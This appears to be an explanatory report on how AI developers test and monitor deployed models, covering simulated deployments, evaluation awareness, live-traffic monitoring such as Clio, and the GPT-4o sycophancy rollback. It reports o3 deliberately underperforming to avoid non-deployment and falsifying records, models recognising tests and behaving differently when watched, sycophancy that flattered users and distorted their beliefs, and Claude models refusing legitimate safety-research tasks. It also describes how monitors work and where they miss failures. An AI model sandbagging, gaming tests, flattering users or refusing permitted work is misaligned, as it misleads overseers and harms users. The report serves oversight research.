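The researchers tested two possible reasons the forecasts failed. People might have brought different conversations to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, or the simulated environment might have differed from the live product. To measure the effect of the environment, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own live conversations. Because the conversations matched exactly, any gap between the regenerated and original replies had to come from the environment. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they compared the regenerated replies with those GPT-5.4 had written in conversations from GPT-5.2's time.

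The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed. If they are right, the result supports only the weak claim from the start of the report, because better engineering would remove much of the gap between test and live use.

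In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers to safety questions looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a safety test in the default configuration can miss a failure that their users will encounter. Kaplan induced the problem deliberately in a small model, and it is unclear how often anything similar happens by accident.

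Changes in conversations are harder to eliminate through engineering. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the failure rate varied more within a single model's time in use than between one release and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. The researchers concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations, rather than those from a longer period.

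Tool use also makes realistic testing harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, editing them and sending requests over a network. A developer cannot easily recreate the exact state of all the systems those calls reach, and letting the unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulation, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access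 to network services. This raised the error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a stronger judge might notice differences that it missed.

Even a perfect simulation would have limits. The sample could miss rare failures. If a new model has abilities its predecessor lacked, old conversations may contain no requests that trigger the failures associated with them. And because the same graders score the simulated and live replies, a close match between the forecast and live results shows only that the forecast predicted what those graders would count as failures.

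### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's production traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use the method by repeating it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users let researchers publish what they typed in return for free access to ChatGPT. The team took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

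Forecasts made from WildChat were less accurate but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full written reasoning, which the graders rely on to detect several kinds of deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the missing reasoning matters.

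WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its conversations came from ChatGPT users. It contains ordinary chat, so it would be a poor guide to how an agent behaves with tools. An outsider making forecasts before release would still need the developer to provide the model.

### Whether models can tell a test from live use

Deployment simulation was partly a response to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which became hard to ignore in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that testers had received this reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

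A model might recognise a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Researchers have measured the first two much more thoroughly than the third.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The transcripts included tests of coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming. For every type of test, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests. It gave the same label to only 5.4% of real conversations, many of which involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Its explanations mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

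For simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real traffic, as were the rates at which the model's reasoning mentioned a test or discussed how someone might be overseeing it. But in the two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of live ones.

This comparison favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. In practice, a developer testing a new model replays conversations with an older one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the older model's style can matter. Six models judged real coding conversations involving each of the six, and every judge rated the ones with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. OpenAI's one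 relevant result is reassuring, at least for models from the same company. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast that GPT-5.4 would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the live figure was 2.2.

EvalDetectBench is a benchmark for comparing how well models recognise tests. Researchers at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, built it with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It contains 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each one and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether someone is likely to use the output or to score it. Different questions work best for different models, so the researchers choose a separate set for each model.

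Each score is the chance that a model will rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always scored highest. GPT-5.2 separated OpenAI's test transcripts from real ones almost perfectly. The scores here may be lower because the benchmark's real conversations include many coding sessions, which can look like tests.

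Both methods ask the model directly, which may raise a suspicion it would not otherwise have had. Li and colleagues regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That holds only if the model answers truthfully, which nobody has verified.

### Realistic settings and suspicious tasks

More realistic simulation can make a test harder for a model to recognise, but only up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while another model imitated the user and the tools. To make the setting convincing, the researchers worked out and copied the way Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, formats its requests and tools.

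A model might suspect a test because the environment looks fake or because the task is one that only a tester would set. To check the environment alone, the researchers then took ordinary coding tasks from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. When the models compared a simulated session with a real one, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation, and the best was right 62% of the time.

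The models could still recognise the sabotage tests, and their outputs often gave the unusually sensitive or high-stakes situation as the reason. More realistic tools cannot fix this, because some of the most serious risks arise only in tasks that models rarely perform in live use. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the live tasks look equally suspicious. A model given such research tasks in live use would then be as likely to treat them as a test, so the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

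The tests produced no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. Two of the Claude models did often refuse to help with safety research, and this carried over to live use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI staff with their real work, once when asked to format text describing the test scenarios. These two incidents are only anecdotal, but they show that a model can behave the same way in real use as it does in a scenario it might recognise as a test.

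### Why counting mentions can mislead

The simplest way to monitor evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, but results from the AISI case study suggest that this count may be unreliable. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 17.1% of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Opus was slightly better at recognising the tests when the researchers asked directly.

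The next model made the discrepancy much larger. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, recount what AISI found when it compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who had counted only how often each model mentioned being tested would have concluded that the newer model was much less aware of tests. A low count does not show that the model failed to recognise the test, though a high count is still informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that an outside evaluator once declined to give a verdict on a model because it mentioned being tested so often.

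Examiners with white-box access could try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it recognises a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues tried this on six open models. In each model, the activity in at least one layer allowed a simple classifier to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. But the classifier's scores barely correlated with whether the model mentioned a test on the same prompt. The classifier may have detected silent awareness, or only differences in topic and style between the two sets of prompts.

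To tell these apart, researchers need cases where they know whether a model has recognised a test. To create such a case, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to include a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, while keeping any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then tried three ways of predicting from the model's internal activity whether the sign would appear. None was reliable. The best version of each method had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

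The sign was an imperfect guide to evaluation awareness because it mostly tracked exam-style questions. It appeared on nearly every item in a well-known multiple-choice exam but on only 5% of the harmful requests in a standard safety benchmark. Even so, detecting it should have been easier than detecting awareness that leaves no trace in the answer. For now, deeper access does not seem to let auditors dependably detect evaluation awareness.

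### Whether awareness changes behaviour, and in which direction

The previous section's calculation assumed that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. More generally, suppose it recognises a share $r$ of test prompts, fails at a rate $p_a$ on those, and fails at a rate $p_u$ on the rest. Testers then observe a failure rate of

$$r\,p_a + (1-r)\,p_u$$

When $p_a$ is zero, this gives the earlier result, and testers underestimate the problem. But if $r = 0.9$, $p_u = 1\%$ and $p_a = 5\%$, they measure a rate of 4.6% and overestimate the problem.

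Li and colleagues give reasons to expect tests to err in both directions. A model might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform, or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how a task will be scored or overseen. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model learned that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. Between a late stage of training and release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, while misbehaviour, such as deliberately answering badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

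In another test, which gave o3 a reason to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% over the same period and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the test. In the second case, the improvement would be a poor guide to live use.

These are correlations. Stronger evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to treat a prompt as a test. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) showed that such changes affect safety-related behaviour, including how often a model complies with harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues add that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. They also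 cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, Knecht's team inserted or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open models, and this changed the models' answers only slightly, if at all.

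The results can be reconciled if a model's behaviour depends more on its internal recognition of a test than on what it writes about the test. Editing the text would then remove little of the influence, while altering internal activity would remove much more. That would also fit the weak link that Heidari and colleagues found between internal recognition and written text. But it would not explain why Schoen and colleagues saw an effect from editing text. That difference may come from the models and tests the researchers used.

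Altering a model's internal activity can also have side effects. When Heidari and colleagues did this to make models mention being tested more often, strong alterations could cause a model to return empty answers. A change in safety behaviour after such an intervention might therefore have causes other than awareness of being tested. Kaplan offers further evidence that the effect of awareness can be small. In the study of harmful medical advice, behaviour changed just as much on the safety questions that looked most like tests as on the others.

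There is good evidence that models recognise most standard tests, but much less agreement on how this affects the results. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the test gives it a reason to do. Developers cannot correct a test result by a fixed amount, because they do not know the size or even the direction of the bias.

The same uncertainty affects monitoring. The metagaming researchers warn that a model that behaves well only when it expects oversight could misbehave in live conversations it believes nobody is recording. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies in a sample of live traffic, and the model showed no awareness of being in live use in any of these cases.

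### Who is asking

A model may also behave differently depending on who is testing it. The term "user awareness" covers both this change in behaviour and the model's inference about who it is talking to. Coding agents often have the information needed for this inference. Claude Code, for example, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads.

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study of this effect with the research organisation Transluce. They gave Claude Sonnet models the same prompts under 280 identities, in four groups of 70:

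- well-known people in AI, with an emphasis on safety researchers;
- invented people with the same employers as the first group;
- celebrities from outside AI, such as actors and athletes;
- invented members of the general public, as the baseline.

The model had four tasks: predicting how it would act in ethical dilemmas and saying how confident it was, estimating its chances of solving hard questions, grading answers from AI assistants, and responding to requests close to the line between harmless and harmful. None gave it a reason to treat one person differently from another.

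The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. It was more likely to reason before responding, by 10 percentage points on borderline requests, but it refused about as often as it did with members of the public. Invented employees of the same organisations produced smaller shifts in confidence and grading in the same direction, so the effect depended on the person's name as well as the employer.

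Some people had much larger effects. Only 23 of the 280 identities were well-known safety researchers, but they took eight of the top ten places when the team ranked people by the size of the overall change. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and 8.1 points more likely to give substantive help. For the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI, it was 14 points more likely to be suspicious. Zhong and colleagues stress that these results are not evidence about the people themselves, and they think the behaviour is almost certainly an accident of training.

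The effect also appears in models other than Claude. The researchers ran a smaller comparison on 24 models from six families, with five identities and two of the tasks. Askell's name lowered the stated confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The names with the largest effect vary between models. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked 45th, and the largest shifts came with the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk.

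A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would rarely detect this. In the main experiment, the Claude models mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials and the possibility that they were being tested in 1.5%. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some mentions, but confidence still dropped when they switched reasoning off.

This is a problem for tests run by insiders. Well-known safety researchers are among the people most likely to probe a model by hand, and the behaviour they see may differ slightly from what the public sees. Evidence from a company's internal use of a model before release has the same problem. The simulated Codex sessions, for example, came from OpenAI staff, so they are better for forecasting how a model will treat employees than how it will treat customers. Invented names do not solve the problem, because a test that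 uses only fictional people cannot show how a model treats real and powerful ones.

The study does not show that models hide failures from researchers. The average refusal rate did not change, and the model became more helpful to Askell with borderline requests, which would make a problem easier for her to find. Most employees are not famous, and an automated test with no user identity gives the model no one to recognise. The experiments also measured short responses to fixed prompts, so it is unknown whether the effect grows over a long task. Insiders can easily check for the effect by repeating a test under an unknown name with an ordinary email address, as Zhong and colleagues did.

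## What operators learn from monitoring live use

Once a system is in use, its operator no longer has to guess what people will ask it or build a convincing imitation of the product. But failures are hard to find, because users of popular chatbots send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read, and many of the messages concern private matters. Operators therefore use language models for most of the reading.

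### How a monitoring pipeline works

One well-documented example is Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to analyse conversations with its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with roughly six steps:

1. Analysts choose which traffic to examine. They may take a random sample or have Claude pick out conversations on one subject, as they did with US politics before the 2024 elections.
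2. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out anything that could identify a person or a small group.
3. A model gives each conversation a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning it looks.
4. Software groups conversations with similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group.
5. Staff browse the groups on a kind of map. If one looks suspicious, a few authorised people may read the conversations behind it.
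6. Those people decide whether to act, for example by closing accounts. Anthropic takes no automatic action on Clio's output alone.

Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a trial on 19,476 invented conversations, it put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. However, sorting conversations by topic is probably easier than recognising a failure.

When Anthropic studies ordinary usage, Clio also discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details. The model grades each description from 1 (contains names or locations) to 5 (contains only general details), according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such summaries. Anthropic turns both protections off for safety investigations because staff need to trace a suspicious group back to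 its accounts. Keeping them on would give users more privacy but would also hide abuse by one or two accounts.

OpenAI monitors its own staff's coding agents with a system that rates alerts by severity. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions set off a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious signs of misalignment such as "coherent scheming".

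The monitor also flagged every problem that employees had reported separately, and it found others. That is encouraging, but as with capture–recapture, the overlap is weak evidence about subtler misbehaviour that both the employees and the monitor may miss.

Operators have no common standard for when to step in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. Some participants wanted "deviation thresholds", or limits on how far a system's performance may depart from normal before someone must review or correct it. One said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly.

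### What live traffic revealed

Some abuse can't be seen in any single conversation. Through Clio, Anthropic found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, found that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

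Monitoring can also expose mistakes in an operator's other safeguards. Anthropic compared Clio's concern scores with the results of the classifiers it uses to flag harmful conversations. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups, so staff could look for errors where they differed. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Because Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as the truth, the comparison would have missed any error that both systems made.

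OpenAI had a similar experience with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. This was fairly easy because few people were using the model, unlike in the next case, which involved hundreds of millions of people.

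### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

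OpenAI had three kinds of evidence before the launch:

- Offline tests, which the company runs without users, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

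OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the other results. It began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts users' complaints that the model had become fawning. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that faults found after deployment usually need fixing sooner than a developer can retrain the whole model. OpenAI could go back to an older version, but an operator may not always have a safe one.

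Monitoring after the full release found the problem quickly. OpenAI's earlier A/B test had missed it and favoured the launch, even though the test also observed real users. One likely reason is that the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also helped to train the model, and a model trained to please raters will tend to score well on their ratings.

Software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers (Willison, 2025). That is a fair criticism of this launch, but easier to make in hindsight. Testers may also feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and we can't tell from one case how often their unease is justified.

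OpenAI said it would now treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle updates.

### Long conversations and mental distress

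OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that safeguards which work in short exchanges can become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. The post also said OpenAI's classifiers had sometimes failed to block harmful content because they underestimated its severity.

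Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of distress and how much a recent update to GPT-5 had helped. The last column below comes from its published pass rates for the old and new versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult test conversations.

| Signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in undesired replies in live use | Fall on difficult tests |
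|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicidal thoughts or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 94% |

These small percentages represent many people. Even with the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in the spring, 0.15% would be 750,000 people a week.

The first two columns describe users and their messages, not failures by ChatGPT, and many of those users may have received good replies. OpenAI published how far undesired replies fell but not how common they were initially, so outsiders cannot calculate how many distressed users received one. Clinicians also sometimes disagreed about what a good reply was, agreeing 71% to 77% of the time when they rated the same responses.

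The findings changed what OpenAI tests before release. It added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests, and wrote a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. It estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. OpenAI built the new mental health and reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Like the Challenging Prompts described earlier, these tests are therefore a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use.

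Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which a person hints at harmful intent in one chat and makes a seemingly innocent request in another. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of such cases with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user with suspicion.

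### Why most alerts about rare failures are wrong

OpenAI warns that its distress figures are sensitive to small differences in measurement, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the same rate OpenAI estimates for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that a detector catches 95% of these failures and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations.

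In a million conversations, there are 100 failures, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which gives 9,999 false alarms. Of its 10,094 alerts, only 95 are correct, or about 0.94%. In general, the share of alerts that are correct, called precision, is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the prevalence, $s$ is the share of failures the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of other conversations it wrongly flags. Catching every failure would barely help, since it would add only five correct alerts. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 ordinary conversations to about 1 in 10,500.

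An operator with 10 million conversations a day would receive about 100,000 alerts daily. Reviewers would need more than 3,000 hours a day to read them at two minutes each.

A second detector can reduce the number of conversations staff have to review. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the two will both flag about 90 real failures and 100 false alarms in a million conversations. Reviewing only those conversations raises precision to 47%, but misses ten failures instead of five. The gain would be smaller if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes. Grouping similar conversations can also help, because staff who recognise one Dungeons & Dragons conversation as a false alarm can dismiss the rest of its group.

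False alarms also distort estimates of prevalence. In the example, the detector flags just over 1% of conversations, about 100 times the true rate. An operator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

With the right value of $f$, the formula gives 1 in 10,000. But if the detector's true false-alarm rate is 1.01% and the operator believes it is 1%, the estimate doubles to about 2 in 10,000. A published rate near 0.01% is therefore only a rough indication, unless the operator has measured the detector's false-alarm rate very precisely.

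An operator should set its alert threshold according to what happens after an alert. A false alarm that leads ChatGPT to mention a hotline does a user little harm, but one that closes an account or brings in the police could do a lot. For example, under OpenAI's policy in August 2025, a small team reviewed conversations in which people seemed to be planning to hurt others, and could refer imminent threats to law enforcement. The company did not refer cases of self-harm because it wanted to respect users' privacy.

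### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has used Clio to look for a less obvious kind of harm, in which a chatbot leads people to believe or do things that they would not endorse on reflection. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential:

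- reality distortion, such as confirming a user's belief in a plot against them;
- value judgment distortion, where a user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong;
- action distortion, where a user hands over personal decisions, for example by asking Claude to script every message to a partner.

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each form and checked for signs that the user had actually been harmed. Finally, software grouped summaries of similar behaviour so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

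Reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with severe reality distortion potential.

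The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with roughly 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so the overall average greatly understates the risk in personal conversations.

The word "potential" matters because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they do next. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. In some of these, users sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed cases of value judgment distortion, but they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. The researchers think the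 true rates of actual harm are probably higher.

The exact figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would count as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated even 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe for reality distortion, false alarms would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first filter could cause an undercount, because it dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. The finding that severe cases are a small share of conversations but numerous in total seems more reliable than any exact rate.

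Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the GPT-4o episode and suggests that user satisfaction is a poor measure of this kind of failure. Among rated conversations, moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but different people may also have been choosing to give ratings, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

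### Which failures needed real users

Not all of these discoveries required live use. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, so a suitable test could have caught much of the GPT-4o problem. A better test could also have found calculator hacking, which OpenAI later detected in a simulated deployment. Testers can also check whether safeguards weaken in long conversations, once somebody thinks to try it. In these cases, developers mainly learned from live use what to test. This supports only the weak claim that the checks, as people carry them out today, catch different failures.

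Feedback loops between a user and a chatbot are harder to reproduce in tests. In most of the Claude conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew over the conversation. Users asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did, and they built further beliefs on the answer. The deployment simulations described earlier stop after one new reply, so they cannot show this. A longer simulation would need an artificial user who reacts as a frightened or deluded person would. Simulating a relationship that develops over months of separate chats would be harder still.

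New uses pose a different problem, because they may not exist when a model is tested. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Anthropic faced the same problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It had tested for the risks it could think of, and then ran Clio on real sessions to look for others.

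Organised misuse may be the clearest case for monitoring. Testers can check whether Claude will write search-engine keywords, and it probably should write them. But the abuse consisted of many accounts making the same harmless request, and no test of Claude's replies could reveal that pattern.

These examples support the strong claim, but mostly because of timing. Once an operator has seen a new use or a new scheme, testers can imitate it before the next release.

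### What operators cannot see

Monitoring also misses some live use, partly by design. Anthropic's published Clio usage data excluded business customers and developers who connect to Claude directly. Anthropic's safety investigations include some of the developers' traffic but exclude certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. The disempowerment study covered only consumers. A failure that occurs mainly inside banks or hospitals could therefore be common without appearing in any of these figures.

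Clio also looks for patterns across many conversations, so it may overlook a single case of extreme misuse. It cannot detect a plan that someone has divided among several companies' chatbots if each request is harmless by itself. Participants in NIST's workshops said staff may use AI through personal accounts, where their employer has no record of it.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no records of how people use it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer receives no logs from it. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that such models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

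Other harms happen after the conversation ends. A chat log may contain a business plan or a message to an estranged relative, but not the bankruptcy or the argument that followed. Harm can also be spread too thinly for any individual to notice, as when a system slightly disadvantages thousands of people. Asking users has limits too, because participants in the workshops described in NIST's report expected pop-up surveys to attract answers mainly from unhappy people. The report also found that the ways people and AI systems affect each other came up more in the workshops than in the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. But the workshops collected opinions, so they cannot show how often any of these gaps leads to harm.

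Even accurate failure counts can mislead without exposure data, which show how many opportunities there were for the failure to happen. Suppose 8% of conversations about relationships and 1% of those about coding go wrong. If relationships make up 20% of conversations and coding the rest, the overall failure rate is 2.4%. If many programmers then join and relationships fall to 10% of conversations, the rate drops to 1.7%, even though the system has not improved.

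*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this problem affects self-driving cars. California has required companies to report how often automated driving was disengaged in their test cars, but the companies choose different routes and conditions, so a low rate may reflect easier roads. Federal crash reports do not include the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if each car is safer. A company may also look more dangerous because it collects better information about its own crashes than others do.

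One study did better by comparing Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. It needed the company's mileage records, which the public crash databases do not contain. Lin and colleagues note that the operator often has the best data for judging a system and also a stake in the result. They recommend that operators publish their methods and that independent researchers repeat the analysis where they can.

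## What outsiders find without the operator's help

Independent researchers can rarely repeat an operator's analysis, because the operator holds the records it was based on. In a field audit, they collect their own evidence instead. They work without logs or internal documents, but they choose what to look for and do not need the operator to approve the results.

### Ways to audit from outside

Most field audits use one of five designs, or a mixture:

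- Auditors build a test set with known answers and send it to a service that anyone can use. They can send the same set to several companies.
- They create simulated users, which are accounts that software controls, and vary one trait at a time to see how the system's responses change.
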